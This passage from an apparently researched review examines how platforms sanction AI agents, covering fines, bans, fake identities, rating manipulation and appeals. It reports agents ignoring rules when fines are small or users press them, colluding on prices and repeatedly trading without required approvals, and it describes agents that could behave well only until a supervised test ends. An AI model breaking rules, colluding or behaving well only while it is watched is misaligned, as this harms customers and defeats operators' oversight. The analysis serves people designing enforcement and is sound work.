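| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 10% |

Under the strict wording, the small fine reduced compliance in only seven of the twelve models, and by more than 20 percentage points in only three. This does not support the claim in the paper's introduction that information about penalties substantially reduces compliance in every model. Each compliance figure comes from at most 25 trials, so the smaller drops may be due to chance.

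It is also unclear whether the fine itself caused the drop, because the small-fine version stated both the amount and the low chance of an audit. An agent that knows nothing about enforcement may assume that breaking the law has serious consequences, then expect milder ones when it learns that the penalty is small and unlikely. Ordinary deterrence could then explain the drop. Breaking the rule saves $2,400, so by Becker's rule a $2,400 fine deters only if detection is certain, while a $7,200 fine needs a detection rate of one in three. With the $7,200 fine and a "likely" audit, Gemini's compliance under the strict wording returned to 100 per cent.

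Both explanations suggest that an operator should state the rule as a requirement and avoid advertising a penalty that is cheaper than compliance. Even then, agents may break the rule under pressure from a user. With the neutral wording and the small fine, no model followed the rule more than 9 per cent of the time when an employee said the purchase was urgent.

Small fines also reduced collusion only slightly, and sometimes not at all, in a pricing game in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026). A language model acting as warden fined firms a few per cent of their profits. The fines in *Institutional AI*, which started at 35 per cent of a round's profit, worked much better. The size of the fines may explain the difference, but the games also differed, since firms chose prices in the first and quantities in the second.

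Some agents keep breaking rules even when they are fined for each violation. In the simulated marketplace of *Business Arena* (2026), sellers that traded without the required approvals paid about $2,280 per violation. MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 penalised violations and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17.4, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 had none. The weaker models may have accepted the fines as a business cost or failed to follow the approval procedure. There was no version without fines, so it is also impossible to tell whether Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 needed them to comply.

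A restriction does not necessarily show an agent which behaviour to drop. In *Reading the Room* (2026), a newcomer joined a community that had one real norm and several irrelevant habits. The researchers limited its answers to 200 words and made some habits use up much of that limit, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Most models followed the real norm less often and made more mistakes, rather than dropping the habits. A word limit is not a sanction, but the result is another reason to name the violation when imposing one.

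### Choices for the operator

An operator can announce a penalty publicly or tell only the offender. Public notice has the best experimental support. When Okamoto and colleagues added news that another company had been fined, compliance under the neutral wording and small fine rose from 8 to 92 per cent for Grok and from 12 to 80 per cent for Gemini. It barely changed for GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant model. News that another company had escaped an audit reduced compliance, but the effect was clear in only two models. Publishing enforcement records could therefore reduce compliance if they show that most offenders escape. Public notice also does more harm to a wrongly accused agent, but these experiments did not measure that harm.

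Operators also have to decide whether to publish the exact threshold for a penalty. No experiment covered here compares fixed with uncertain thresholds, so the case for either rests on reasoning alone. A fixed threshold helps honest agents stay within the limit, but it also lets dishonest agents cheat right up to it. Ng and Shen's regulator acted when an agent cheated in more than 40 per cent of recent trades. An agent could cheat in exactly 40 per cent and spread the cheating across partners to avoid the other triggers. If the threshold varied at random between 20 and 60 per cent, the same agent would exceed it about half the time, but honest agents would find it harder to tell when a run of accidental failures might get them suspended. An operator can avoid part of this problem by keeping the rule fixed and making only the timing of inspections unpredictable.

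A faster sanction limits harm and is a stronger deterrent. An agent that sends 1,000 spam messages an hour sends 24,000 more if the operator takes a day to act. In the earlier marketplace example, a permanent ban that starts in the next round deters defection if the operator catches 7.4 per cent of violations. If the ban starts ten rounds later, the operator must catch about 21 per cent, because the agent discounts the later loss.

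These figures follow from assumptions about the agent. The experiments do not compare quick and slow penalties directly, but a small test by Cahyono shows why the length of an agent's memory could matter. GPT-6-Luna agents that remembered only their last five rounds stopped colluding as the rewarded rounds dropped out of memory. A penalty that arrives after the agent has forgotten the offence would also mean little to it unless the notice describes what happened. But a quick penalty leaves less time to check the evidence. For dangerous content, Johnson hides it at once and decides later whether to remove it. An operator could similarly start with a short restriction and impose any lasting penalty only after a review.

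Finally, an operator can let a suspended agent return automatically after a fixed time or make it earn its return. Time alone does not repair an agent whose model, instructions and memory stay the same. To earn its return, an agent could be required to complete ten supervised trades without a violation. An agent that cheats at random in 30 per cent of trades would have about a 3 per cent chance of passing (0.7<sup>10</sup>). An honest agent that commits a violation in 2 per cent of trades would have an 82 per cent chance. But an agent that recognises the test can behave well until it ends. Both *Institutional AI* and Ng and Shen reduced sanctions after good behaviour, but neither compared this with automatic return, so the benefit of making agents earn their return remains unproven.

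### Sanction status that software can read

Agents can adapt to a restriction, or route work around a restricted agent, only if they know about the restriction. In *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026) propose a common format for this information. Agents and monitoring programs send short structured messages to a status server, which passes them on to dashboards and other software. An agent's governance status can be normal, sandboxed (working with reduced permissions), quarantined, in violation of a policy, or under review. A message can include a reason code, such as one for a suspected planted instruction.

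In one example, a monitoring agent marks a writing agent as under review. A coordinating agent checks the alert against other evidence and changes the status to quarantined. Other software then stops sending the writing agent work. The writing agent cannot clear this status itself. A monitoring program can lift a restriction that any monitoring program imposed, but only someone with the operator's authority can lift one that the operator imposed. The format therefore suits sanctions that let an agent earn its way back, since someone else has to approve its return.

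The protocol records an agent's health separately from its governance status. If a seller stops delivering because its model provider has cut off its access, the server can show a technical fault instead of misconduct. For agents that exist only while they handle a request, a permanent part of the platform can report and store the status, so the record of a sanction stays outside the agent's memory.

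The protocol is an untested working draft, and it restricts an agent only if other software reads the status and acts on it. The five labels do not show when a restriction ends or what the agent must do to lift it, so an operator would have to add those details for the agent or its deployer to use them. Each status server covers a single deployment, and Gosmar and colleagues leave the sharing of records between servers for later work, so a quarantine on one platform would not appear on another.

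## Can a banned agent return under a new identity?

A sanction record is useful only while the operator can tell which agent it belongs to. If a deployer can open a new account after a ban, the same agent can return with a clean record, a practice called whitewashing.

A deployer can also run many accounts at once and hide that one party controls them all. Such accounts, called Sybil identities, weaken any rule that applies to each account separately. If an operator limits each agent to ten bids an hour, a deployer with 100 identities can send 1,000. Sybil identities can also praise each other, outvote honest agents and replace any that the operator bans.

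People were already opening new accounts to evade bans and coordinating multiple accounts before AI agents, but agents make both easier. A deployer can copy an agent's instructions and memory to a new account, so the agent loses only its history on the platform. *Tempting the Agent* points out that deployers can also automate the creation and coordination of new identities. Operators sometimes notice a return, as Google reportedly did when a developer opened a new account after the OpenClaw restrictions. But Google already knew a lot about its paying subscribers, while many agent platforms know almost nothing about their deployers.

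### What a ban costs an agent that can come back

In the marketplace example, a permanent ban cost an agent 30 units because it lost all its future income there. If the agent can re-enter at once for a cost *k*, the ban costs it only *k*, however permanent the ban is on paper. With a gain of 2 from defecting, a discount factor of 0.9, a detection rate of 0.5 and no false positives, the general deterrence condition becomes

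2 ≤ 0.9 × 0.5 × *k*

so *k* must be at least about 4.4 units. It includes everything the deployer gives up by starting again, such as a registration fee, a forfeited deposit, and the income the agent misses until customers trust it.

If a new account costs only 1 unit, an agent that cheats every round earns 5 units a round and expects to pay 0.45 of that for its next account. This leaves 4.55, compared with 3 for an honest agent. The ban also no longer protects the other participants. At this detection rate, it used to remove a persistent cheat after two defections on average, but now the cheat returns in the next round.

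### Why cheap names make every newcomer suspect

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows that a community can impose *k* through the way it treats newcomers, so an operator doesn't have to charge it in money. The paper studies a large population whose members meet random partners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, eventually leave, and can change their names whenever they like.

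If established members trusted every newcomer, a cheat could take its gain, change its name and be trusted again. Members cannot tell a new arrival from a returning cheat, so they have to treat both with suspicion. In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have a good record, and a cheat that changes its name has to go through this period again.

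In the marketplace, an established agent could defect against a cooperating newcomer, which would then earn 0 instead of 3. The table shows how many such rounds would deter cheating.

| Detection rate | Lowest re-entry cost that deters | Rounds of dues needed | Value of a place to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 1 | 27.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 2 | 24.3 |
| 0.2 | 11.1 | 5 | 17.7 |
| 0.1 | 22.2 | 13 | 7.6 |

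The dues last exactly as long as the suspensions that would deter cheats if nobody could change names, but now every honest newcomer has to serve a period of that length. Established agents gain part of what the newcomers lose, earning 5 instead of 3, but each meeting with a newcomer produces 5 units in total instead of 6. The loss is larger if established agents refuse to trade with newcomers at all.

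Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement can sustain much more cooperation than this one in a large population where members occasionally make mistakes. Without mistakes, a community could trust newcomers by default and become suspicious only after somebody cheats, but regular mistakes would keep it suspicious almost all the time.

They also discussed two ways to treat newcomers better. An entry fee makes it safe to trust newcomers but keeps out those who expect to earn little. A name that nobody can replace removes the problem, but someone has to make sure each person gets only one.

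### When a good reputation becomes a temptation

So far, an agent's gain from cheating has been fixed at 2 units. In practice, customers entrust more money to an agent with a good reputation, so it can steal more. *Tempting the Agent* models reputation with two measures between 0 and 1: level, which is how well customers rate the agent, and maturity, which is how much evidence supports that rating. Both attract business, and raising one has a larger effect when the other is high. In the paper's numerical example, the volume of business is the square root of level × maturity, so an agent with a perfect rating but a maturity of 0.01 attracts only a tenth of the business it would at full maturity.

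Each round, the agent chooses between two actions:

- It can stay honest, earn a fee on its business and decide how much effort to put into quality. Better work is more expensive but improves later ratings.
- It can betray its customers once, keep part of the money they entrusted to it, pay a reset cost and start again with a poor reputation.

In an example market, a fully established agent handles $1,000 of business a round. With the paper's baseline values, an honest agent keeps 6 per cent of its business as a fee, while a cheat can take 70 per cent. Resetting to a new identity costs $50, and the new identity attracts $10 of business a round. The discount factor is 0.9. To keep the arithmetic simple, reputation in this example changes so slowly that each agent's business stays constant unless it cheats.

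| Business per round | Deposit | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating once and restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | None | $180 | $165 |
| $800 | None | $480 | $515 |
| $300 | 10% of business | $171 | $135 |
| $800 | 10% of business | $456 | $435 |

Without a deposit, the smaller agent stays honest and the larger one cheats. A better reputation raises both the future income that the agent would lose and the amount it can steal now, and here the second effect is stronger. The break-even point is about $446 of business a round. In general, under this simplification, temptation grows with reputation if

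share a cheat can take > fee / (1 − discount factor)

The right-hand side is the present value of all future fees on a dollar of business per round. Here it is 0.06 / 0.1 = 0.6, which is less than 0.7. At a discount factor of 0.95 it would be 1.2, and no agent in this market would cheat even without a deposit. An operator therefore cannot assume that its most trusted agents are its safest, particularly if their deployers may soon leave the market.

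A deposit worth 10 per cent of an agent's business makes honesty the better choice for both agents. It also lowers the value of honest work, because locking up the money costs 3 per cent of the deposit per round in this example.

If locking money is expensive, a larger stake can weaken an agent's preference for honesty. Suppose each staked dollar costs 7.5 cents a round and the discount factor is 0.95. An honest agent then pays $1.50 in present value for every dollar it stakes, while a cheat loses the dollar once. This does not lead any honest agent to switch to cheating as long as the fee exceeds the cost of locking the stake, but the effect of stakes too large to meet that condition is an open question. A larger stake also leads honest agents to put less effort into quality, because extra business brings them less profit. *Tempting the Agent* suggests paying interest on stakes to reduce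 both problems.

In the model, a ban can also be worth imposing even if the agent is free to return. An agent that cheats but keeps its account still has most of its reputation after one bad rating. Forcing it to start again destroys far more of its reputation, and in the paper's numerical tests this generally left fewer situations in which an agent gained by cheating.

All of this assumes that customers' ratings reflect how the agent behaved and that a good reputation takes time to rebuild. The paper has no field data to check either assumption.

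### What happened in a public registry

ERC-8004 is a public standard for registering agents on blockchains, in use since January 2026. Anyone can register an agent, and other participants can publish ratings of it. An agent's identity is a lasting entry on a blockchain, but nothing ties that entry to a person or company. Entries are also transferable, so a deployer with a bad record could buy an entry with a good one.

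Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 for *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*. Many of the 173,473 registered agents were empty placeholders. Only 3 per cent of agents on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base had a valid description that listed at least one service.

The registry bars an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can still rate it from a second account. Xiong and colleagues looked for such accounts by tracing who had first sent money to each reviewer, and flagged reviewers with the same first sender as suspected Sybil identities.

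| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Flagged share of reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Flagged share of ratings | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Agents with at least one flagged rating | 411 (26.4%) | 3,510 (81.4%) | 27,499 (96.2%) |
| Agents with no rating left after removal | 247 (15.8%) | 3,356 (77.9%) | 24,822 (86.8%) |

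The percentages in the last two rows are shares of all rated agents. One sentence in the study describes the last row as shares of the affected agents, which does not fit the counts. Among agents with at least one flagged rating, 60, 96 and 90 per cent would have no rating left. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) restates the original figures correctly. On the three blockchains together, about 82 per cent of all rated agents would have no rating left.

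A shared source of money suggests common control but does not prove it, because an exchange or wallet service can be the first to fund many unrelated customers. The behaviour of the largest groups supports the suspicion, however, because their members worked through long lists of agents and gave them similar scores with the same labels. The flagged ratings were not always favourable. Among agents that kept some other ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

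On each blockchain, at least 98.7 per cent of ratings included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Only 6.2 per cent of reviewers on Base had made any payment of the type that agents there commonly use.

Changing a score was also cheap. For the median agent, one top rating was enough to raise its average to 90 out of 100, and it cost $0.0027 on Base and $0.055 on Ethereum. The registry sets almost no limit on the size of a rating, so one extreme value can outweigh many honest ones. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

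In *Tempting the Agent*, a cheat suffers because it must rebuild its reputation slowly. These prices undermine that discipline, because an agent that can buy a high score for less than a cent can return almost for free. The sums at risk were also small, with the median agent on Base having received only $0.70 in payments. The registry therefore shows how easily deployers can manufacture a reputation, but not how much money customers lose as a result.

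### Verified deployers, fees, stakes and probation

An operator that wants a ban to last has to make returning harder, and each way of doing so also burdens honest participants.

The most direct remedy is to tie every agent to a deployer whose identity the operator has checked. To return, a banned deployer then needs another person or company to register on its behalf. That is a serious obstacle for an individual but a small one for a fraudster who can set up new companies. An identity credential also doesn't show how good someone's service is, as Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) note in *Anduin*.

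An entry fee sets *k* directly. In the marketplace, a fee of 4.4 units would deter cheating at a detection rate of 0.5. An honest agent whose place is worth 30 units would still join. An honest agent that expects to earn only 0.4 units a round would not, because its place is worth 4 units, less than the fee.

A refundable stake of 4.4 units deters as well as a fee of the same size and costs honest agents less. If locking up the money costs 1 per cent a round, the present value of that cost is 0.44 units, a tenth of the fee. But the deployer has to raise the full sum first. A flat fee or stake also does little to deter an agent that handles large sums, so the stake should grow with the agent's business.

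Probation makes it costly to start over under a new identity because new agents earn less at first. Suppose the operator limits a new agent to jobs a tenth of the normal size. The agent earns 0.3 units a round instead of 3, so two rounds of probation cost it about 5.1 units in present value, enough to deter cheating. Smaller jobs also limit what customers can lose before they know whether the agent is reliable. However, if probation depends only on an account's age, a deployer can open spare accounts in advance and wait until they are old enough. The operator should instead base probation on work completed for established customers, although a deployer can also use Sybil identities to pose as customers.

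### Ratings built from payments

Ramji and colleagues try to solve that problem with records of past payments. Their system, Anduin, rates sellers separately for each buyer. It starts from sellers the buyer has already paid, finds other customers of those sellers, and looks at where else those customers spend money. A deployer can easily create fake customers to pay its own agent, but they affect a buyer's ratings only if they also pay a seller that buyer already uses, and that money leaves the deployer's control.

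For example, a buyer has paid $4 to a translation agent. A second customer has paid $8 to the same agent and $8 to a data checker that the buyer has never tried, and a third has paid $1 to each. Anduin treats these payments as pipes of limited capacity and measures how much could flow from the buyer through the translation agent and its customers to the data checker. The strictest version gives the data checker a rating of 4, because the buyer's $4 payment limits the flow. A second version counts each customer separately and gives 4 + 1 = 5. A third lets customers share the capacity and gives 8. In all three, a deployer that spends *m* dollars at outside sellers can give its own agent a rating of at most *m*, however many identities it creates.

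The researchers tested the ratings on 90 days of agents' payments. They checked how often each method put the seller that a buyer would try next at the top of that buyer's list. They also calculated how much a fake seller would have to spend to reach the top of every buyer's list. The lists had about 380 sellers on average.

| Rating based on | Next seller ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
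|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of shared customers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin, third version | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Anduin predicted purchases about as well as a count of shared customers and was 23 times as expensive to manipulate. The $8,259 cost equals 20 per cent of what the 813 buyers in the test had spent. A place in the top 25 would cost a fake seller only 1.3 per cent of that spending, and first place on the largest buyer's list would cost $291, or 2.3 per cent of what that buyer had spent. The test also covered only 813 of the 136,646 buyers in the data, because few of the others later tried an established seller they hadn't used before.

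A more basic weakness is that a payment does not show whether the customer was satisfied. A customer who paid for a translation and received nothing leaves the same record as one who received a good translation, and the payment may even raise the cheat's rating. Cheated customers are less likely to pay again, but about half the buyer–seller pairs in the data had only one payment. The cost calculation also assumes that the attacker controls none of the sellers that a buyer already uses. A deployer that runs one popular honest agent could use it to promote a dishonest one at little cost.

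Anduin makes it harder for a banned agent to return with an instant reputation, but it does not identify an established agent that has begun to cheat. It also disadvantages honest newcomers, because a new seller has no rating until one of the relevant customers buys from it.

### Limits on what customers can lose

Zhang and colleagues' AgentValve system limits the damage a returning cheat can do. Each participant extends a limited amount of trust, measured in money, to others. A payment goes through only if a chain of trust from buyer to seller can cover it, and the system reserves that trust until the buyer gives feedback. Good feedback frees the reserved trust and adds a direct link from buyer to seller, while bad feedback destroys the reserved trust.

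Suppose two honest agents each extend $10 of trust to a group of dishonest ones. Honest buyers can then have at most $20 at risk with that group at any time, whether it has five identities or 10,000. A new seller can buy its first link from a trusted founding member for a nonrefundable fee. A $5 fee lets the seller accept up to $5 through that link, so it gains nothing by stealing the first $5.

The researchers confirmed the limit with up to 10,000 Sybil identities. Under the two simpler comparison policies, the money at risk grew with every identity. That contrast follows from the test's design, so the number of ordinary payments the system allowed is more informative. On a network built from Ethereum transactions, it allowed at most 50 of 100 sampled payments. For 44 of the 100, the network did not contain enough trust by any route. Simulated networks with more links allowed nearly all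 payments.

The limit applies to the money at risk at any one moment, not to total losses. If a cheated buyer misses the deadline for feedback, the system frees the reserved trust and the seller can cheat again. An honest seller also gains trust as it satisfies more customers, and it could later cheat them all at once. AgentValve thus limits the temptation to exploit a good reputation but does not remove it. If chains can have up to ten links, a malicious buyer that pays honest sellers $1 can also use false complaints to destroy up to $9 of trust between honest agents.

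AgentValve may also be too expensive for small jobs. Approving a simple payment costs between $0.04 and $0.21 on Ethereum, while the median payment in Ramji and colleagues' data was $0.01.

| Remedy | What a banned deployer needs to return | Who else bears a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Verified deployer | Another person's or company's identity | Everyone who has to prove who they are |
| Entry fee | The fee again | All newcomers, especially those who earn little |
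| Stake | Another deposit | Deployers with little money, and anyone banned by mistake |
| Probation | Time on small jobs | All newcomers |
| Anduin | Real spending at established sellers | New sellers without a rating |
| AgentValve | A fee and trust from honest buyers | Buyers whose payments the system refuses |

### One copy, every copy or the deployer's whole fleet?

An operator also has to decide what to ban. Reid and colleagues describe an agent as a language model with a harness, which is software that turns the model's output into actions, and a scaffold, which adds tools and memory. A deployer can run many copies of the same combination or replace any part of it, so an agent with a new model and the old instructions may or may not be the same agent. None of the studies above compares the possible targets of a ban, so an operator has to reason about which to choose without direct evidence.

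Restricting one running copy makes sense if the fault is in that copy, for example because someone planted instructions in its memory. But if the deployer's instructions are at fault, the next copy will behave the same way.

Restricting every agent built on a certain model makes sense if the model is at fault. In *Business Arena*, for instance, some models repeatedly traded without the required approvals while others never did. But such a ban also restricts well-behaved agents from unrelated deployers. It is hard to enforce, too, because a platform usually receives only an agent's messages, and a deployer can misstate which model produced them.

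Restricting the deployer's whole fleet removes the easiest way for a banned agent to return and greatly strengthens deterrence. If a deployer runs ten agents whose places on the platform are worth 30 units each, one cheat puts 300 units at risk, and a detection rate of 0.7 per cent is enough to deter it. Fleet-wide restriction also makes mistakes more damaging. If the operator wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest agents each round, a fleet of ten has nearly a 10 per cent chance of losing all its places in any round. If each agent in a fleet of 1,000 has a 0.1 per cent chance of an accidental violation in a month, the chance of at least one violation that month is 63 per cent. A fleet-wide ban should therefore depend on the rate of violations or on evidence that the deployer intended them.

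The pattern of violations can help the operator choose whether to restrict a model, a deployer or a single copy. If agents from many deployers break the same rule and all use one model, the model is the likely cause. If one deployer's agents break the rule whichever model they use, the deployer is the likely cause. If only one copy breaks the rule, the operator can restrict that copy first and extend the restriction if the problem returns.

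All this requires the operator to know which agents have the same deployer, and public records can be misleading. Xiong and colleagues found that an account associated with a platform called Nookplot had registered 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. An operator that treated the registering account as the deployer would punish thousands of unrelated owners for one agent's conduct.

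### The price of identification

Checking deployers' identities would solve much of this problem, but it would also burden people who have done nothing wrong. Some lack the documents that an operator accepts, and others can't justify the delay or paperwork for an agent that earns a few cents per job. Stored identity documents are also a target for thieves. And once every agent carries its deployer's name, anyone with access to the records can see what that person buys, sells and asks about, which a journalist or a patient may have good reason to keep private.

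An operator can limit these drawbacks by requiring identification only for high-stakes work. Deployers could remain unidentified if their agents take only small jobs and leave a deposit, but they would have to verify their identity before running agents that handle large sums or customers' passwords.

The operator can enforce a ban without knowing who a deployer is, as long as it can tell whether it has banned that deployer before. Friedman and Resnick's irreplaceable names would make this possible. An issuer gives each person only one name for a given platform, and cryptography prevents the issuer from learning which name belongs to whom. People could still lend or sell their names, and companies would need separate rules because one person can own several companies.

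Wrongful bans also do more harm when agents cannot replace their names. In the marketplace, an honest agent that is wrongly banned loses 4.4 units if it can pay to return, but all 30 if it cannot. An operator that gives banned agents no other way to return therefore needs an appeal process that can quickly reverse a wrongful ban.

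## How does enforcement affect trust in the platform?

A wrongful ban hurts the banned agent and can also affect whether others stay on the platform. Users who buy from agents or read their posts want protection from bad ones. Deployers want that too, but they also risk having an honest agent banned by mistake. Other agents may choose where to trade without trusting anyone in the human sense. They decide where to send work based on their instructions and the records they can see, so enforcement influences them only through earnings, ratings and published sanctions.

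### Lax and harsh enforcement

Both kinds of failure can drive honest agents out of the marketplace. Suppose an honest agent could earn 2 units a round elsewhere, and joining this marketplace costs its deployer 5 units of set-up work. If a share *y* of its partners defect, the agent earns 3(1 − *y*) units a round here, which is 1 − 3*y* more than elsewhere. The operator wrongly bans each honest agent with probability *q* per round, and a banned agent moves to the other market. With a discount factor of 0.9, joining is worthwhile if

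(1 − 3*y*) / (0.1 + 0.9*q*) ≥ 5

| Enforcement | Partners that defect (*y*) | Wrongful bans per round (*q*) | Gain from joining, before set-up cost | Does the honest agent join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 20% | 0% | 4.0 | No |
| Moderate | 5% | 2% | 7.2 | Yes |
| Harsh | 1% | 12% | 4.7 | No |

Honest agents leave the lax marketplace, but cheats have good reason to stay because each earns 4.2 units a round. The harsh marketplace has very few cheats, but honest deployers can't expect to keep their accounts long enough to recover the set-up cost.

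Customers lose when the operator misses fraudulent agents and when it bans honest ones. If a customer gains 4 units from a successful job and loses 6 from a fraudulent one, hiring agents stops being worthwhile once more than 40 per cent of jobs are fraudulent. A customer may lose just as much if a wrongful ban removes an honest supplier halfway through a job. Customers rarely know how often either error happens, so they have to judge the operator by their own experience and by how it explains its decisions.

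### How Reddit users respond to removals

The best evidence on explanations comes from people on Reddit, where volunteer moderators run the forums. Moderators can remove a post without telling its author, and in most forums they do, which lets researchers compare explained and unexplained removals.

Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed 907 users a few hours after moderators removed one of their posts. About 60 per cent disagreed that the removal was fair, and 24 per cent agreed. More than a third did not understand the reason, and 42 per cent had not noticed the removal until the researchers contacted them.

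About 40 per cent said they had received an explanation. These users considered the removal fairer (standardised coefficient 0.384) and were slightly more likely to say they would post again (0.088). Squaring the coefficients gives a rough estimate that explanations account for about 15 per cent of the variation in perceived fairness, but less than 1 per cent of the variation in intention to post again.

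Users who found the rules clear also considered the removal of their posts fairer. But those who said they had read the rules before posting considered it less fair (−0.314 in the paper's regression table, although its abstract reports the opposite). This may be because people who try to follow the rules feel more aggrieved when they still lose a post. Some respondents complained that moderators had removed posts that complied. Publishing a rule may therefore do little for trust if the operator enforces it inconsistently.

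The survey cannot show that explanations caused these differences. Moderators may explain clear violations more often than doubtful ones, and users who feel wronged may be less likely to remember an explanation. More than half of the respondents were aged 18 to 24, and 81 per cent were men.

Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* and found that explaining why a post was removed was associated with lower odds that the user's later posts would be removed. Explanations from bots were about as effective as those from human moderators, which is encouraging for operators that want to automate notices.

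The University of Florida's Warrington College of Business describes a study by Qiu and a co-author that followed about 10,000 users in 40 forums. After having a post removed, users broke fewer rules and their posts received more upvotes, particularly if they had received an explanation or guidelines. Users also seemed to learn from seeing other people's posts removed. The college contrasts removals with bans, which often cause resentment and defiance.

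*Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2023) examined users who saw moderation explanations given to others, using 85.5 million posts by 5.9 million users of two large forums over 13 months. These bystanders became more active afterwards than similar users who had not seen an explanation. This suggests that visible, explained enforcement does not drive away the remaining users, although matching users on past behaviour cannot rule out every other difference between them.

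All four studies concern removed posts, so they cannot show how honest users react when an operator suspends someone's account. The effect may also vary with who moderates and how the notice is worded. *Who, Why, and How*, which covers 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit, criticises earlier research for treating all moderation as the same.

### Does this apply to agents?

An explanation can help a person learn a forum's norms, but how much it changes an agent's conduct depends on the model, as Cahyono's audit messages showed. Although TomWikiAssist's complaints resembled resentment, the deployer is the one who may resent a ban and who decides whether to leave the platform, correct the agent or open another account.

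Explanations could also help dishonest deployers more than they help dishonest Reddit users. A deployer with a hundred accounts can compare the notices sent to each and work out what the operator detects. The operator can limit this by stating which rule the agent broke and what the agent did, without describing the detection method.

There is little direct evidence about trust in agent marketplaces. No published study appears to measure whether customers or deployers trust a marketplace more after it restricts an agent.

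*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) provides the closest evidence on customers' trust. It studies markets for expert services, where the expert knows better than the customer what the customer needs. Earlier research had found that people trust machines less than they trust humans to act in others' interests. In these experiments, markets with human experts and customers generally worked better than markets with AI experts, partly because customers trusted the human experts more. Markets improved when human experts used a language model and customers could see which objective the expert had given it. This gives operators a reason to disclose the objective an agent's deployer gave it, but the experiments did not involve suspensions or bans.

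Simulations usually measure trust indirectly. In Lei and colleagues' simulated shop, total sales rose when sellers could leave deposits. This could mean that buyers were more willing to take a risk, but the buyers were language models. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), which simulates a market where agents represent both customers and businesses, argues that systems for establishing trust become essential when agents are easy to manipulate. Its experiments also used only agents, so they cannot show how people would respond.

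### A fair procedure

*If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties* (Bouzoukas, 2026) proposes duties for marketplaces that distribute extensions, add-ons that give an agent new abilities such as reading files or sending messages. In its example, a finance team installs an extension to reconcile invoices. A week later, a supplier reports that the extension has forwarded a confidential attachment. Nobody can tell which extension ran or whether disabling it has stopped it.

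Bouzoukas argues that a marketplace should be able to tell from its own records what ran, what access it had, what it changed and when it was stopped. The table adapts his six duties to a platform that hosts agents.

| Duty for an extension marketplace | Equivalent for a platform that hosts agents |
|---|---|
| Verify the publisher and track versions | Record the deployer and any declared changes to the agent |
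| Disclose access in plain language | Show customers which data and tools the agent uses |
| Restrict risky actions by default | Set low initial limits on payments and mass messages |
| Give users a readable activity history | Let customers and deployers see what the agent did |
| Provide a working kill switch | Make a suspension stop pending jobs as well as new ones |
| Remove abusive extensions within a stated time and notify users | Tell affected customers promptly about a suspension |

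These duties mainly protect users. They don't include giving a publisher reasons for a removal or a way to challenge it. Bouzoukas also wants marketplaces to publish the share of extensions with verified publishers and clear disclosures, and how long it usually takes to disable and remove a malicious extension. An operator that quickly removed many honest extensions could score well on both measures.

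Deployers need protection when an operator restricts their agents. For example, an operator that suspends a translation agent for a week because it failed to deliver three orders should have published the delivery rule beforehand. The suspension notice should identify the orders, the rule and the length of the suspension, and explain how to appeal. The operator should also keep a log of the delivery attempts, which might show that the customer's server had rejected the files. Because the operator controls that log, it could give the deployer a signed copy of each entry when the event happens, so that neither side can alter the record unnoticed.

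A human reviewer should see this evidence and have the power to reverse the decision. A reviewer who sees only the detection system's score is likely to repeat the system's mistakes. The review should also be quick. An honest agent's place in the marketplace is worth 30 units, and a wrongfully banned agent loses 5.7 of them if the operator reverses the ban after two rounds, but 19.5 if the appeal takes ten.

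Platforms should also offer a way to lift a justified suspension, and tell the deployer whether that means waiting, repairing the agent or completing supervised trades. Otherwise, an honest deployer whose agent malfunctioned has much the same reason to open a new account as a dishonest deployer does.

Finally, the operator should publish its error rates, and it should not estimate them from appeals alone. Suppose the operator bans 1,000 agents in a year, 100 deployers appeal, and reviewers correctly reverse 40 bans. At least 4 per cent of the bans were wrong, but some deployers who never appealed may also have been innocent. If independent reviewers check 200 randomly chosen bans and find 30 errors, about 15 per cent of all bans were wrong, with a margin of error of roughly 5 percentage points.

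The operator should publish this share as well as its false-positive rate, which can be low even when many bans are wrong. The operator could also estimate how many offenders it misses by checking a sample of the agents it did not ban.

### When the operator sells its own agent

An operator that runs its own agent can gain by restricting competitors' agents, as the disputes over Amazon's store illustrate, but its security concerns may still be valid.

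An agent that uses a customer's login can often do whatever the customer can do. The operator usually cannot see how the agent's provider stores passwords or protects the agent from planted instructions. Even an honest provider's agent can become dangerous through an extension. Bouzoukas cites a February 2026 report by VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, that found hundreds of malicious extensions in a public marketplace. Some extensions in OpenClaw's marketplace delivered software that stole login details. An operator that waited to restrict a rival's agent until it had harmed customers would fail to protect them.

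An operator can also use its power to restrict agents to limit competition, by keeping out agents that would send customers to cheaper sellers or bypass its advertising. Customers then have less choice, and rivals cannot show that their agents are safe because the operator never lets those agents run. Users who suspect a commercial motive may also start to ignore the operator's genuine security warnings.

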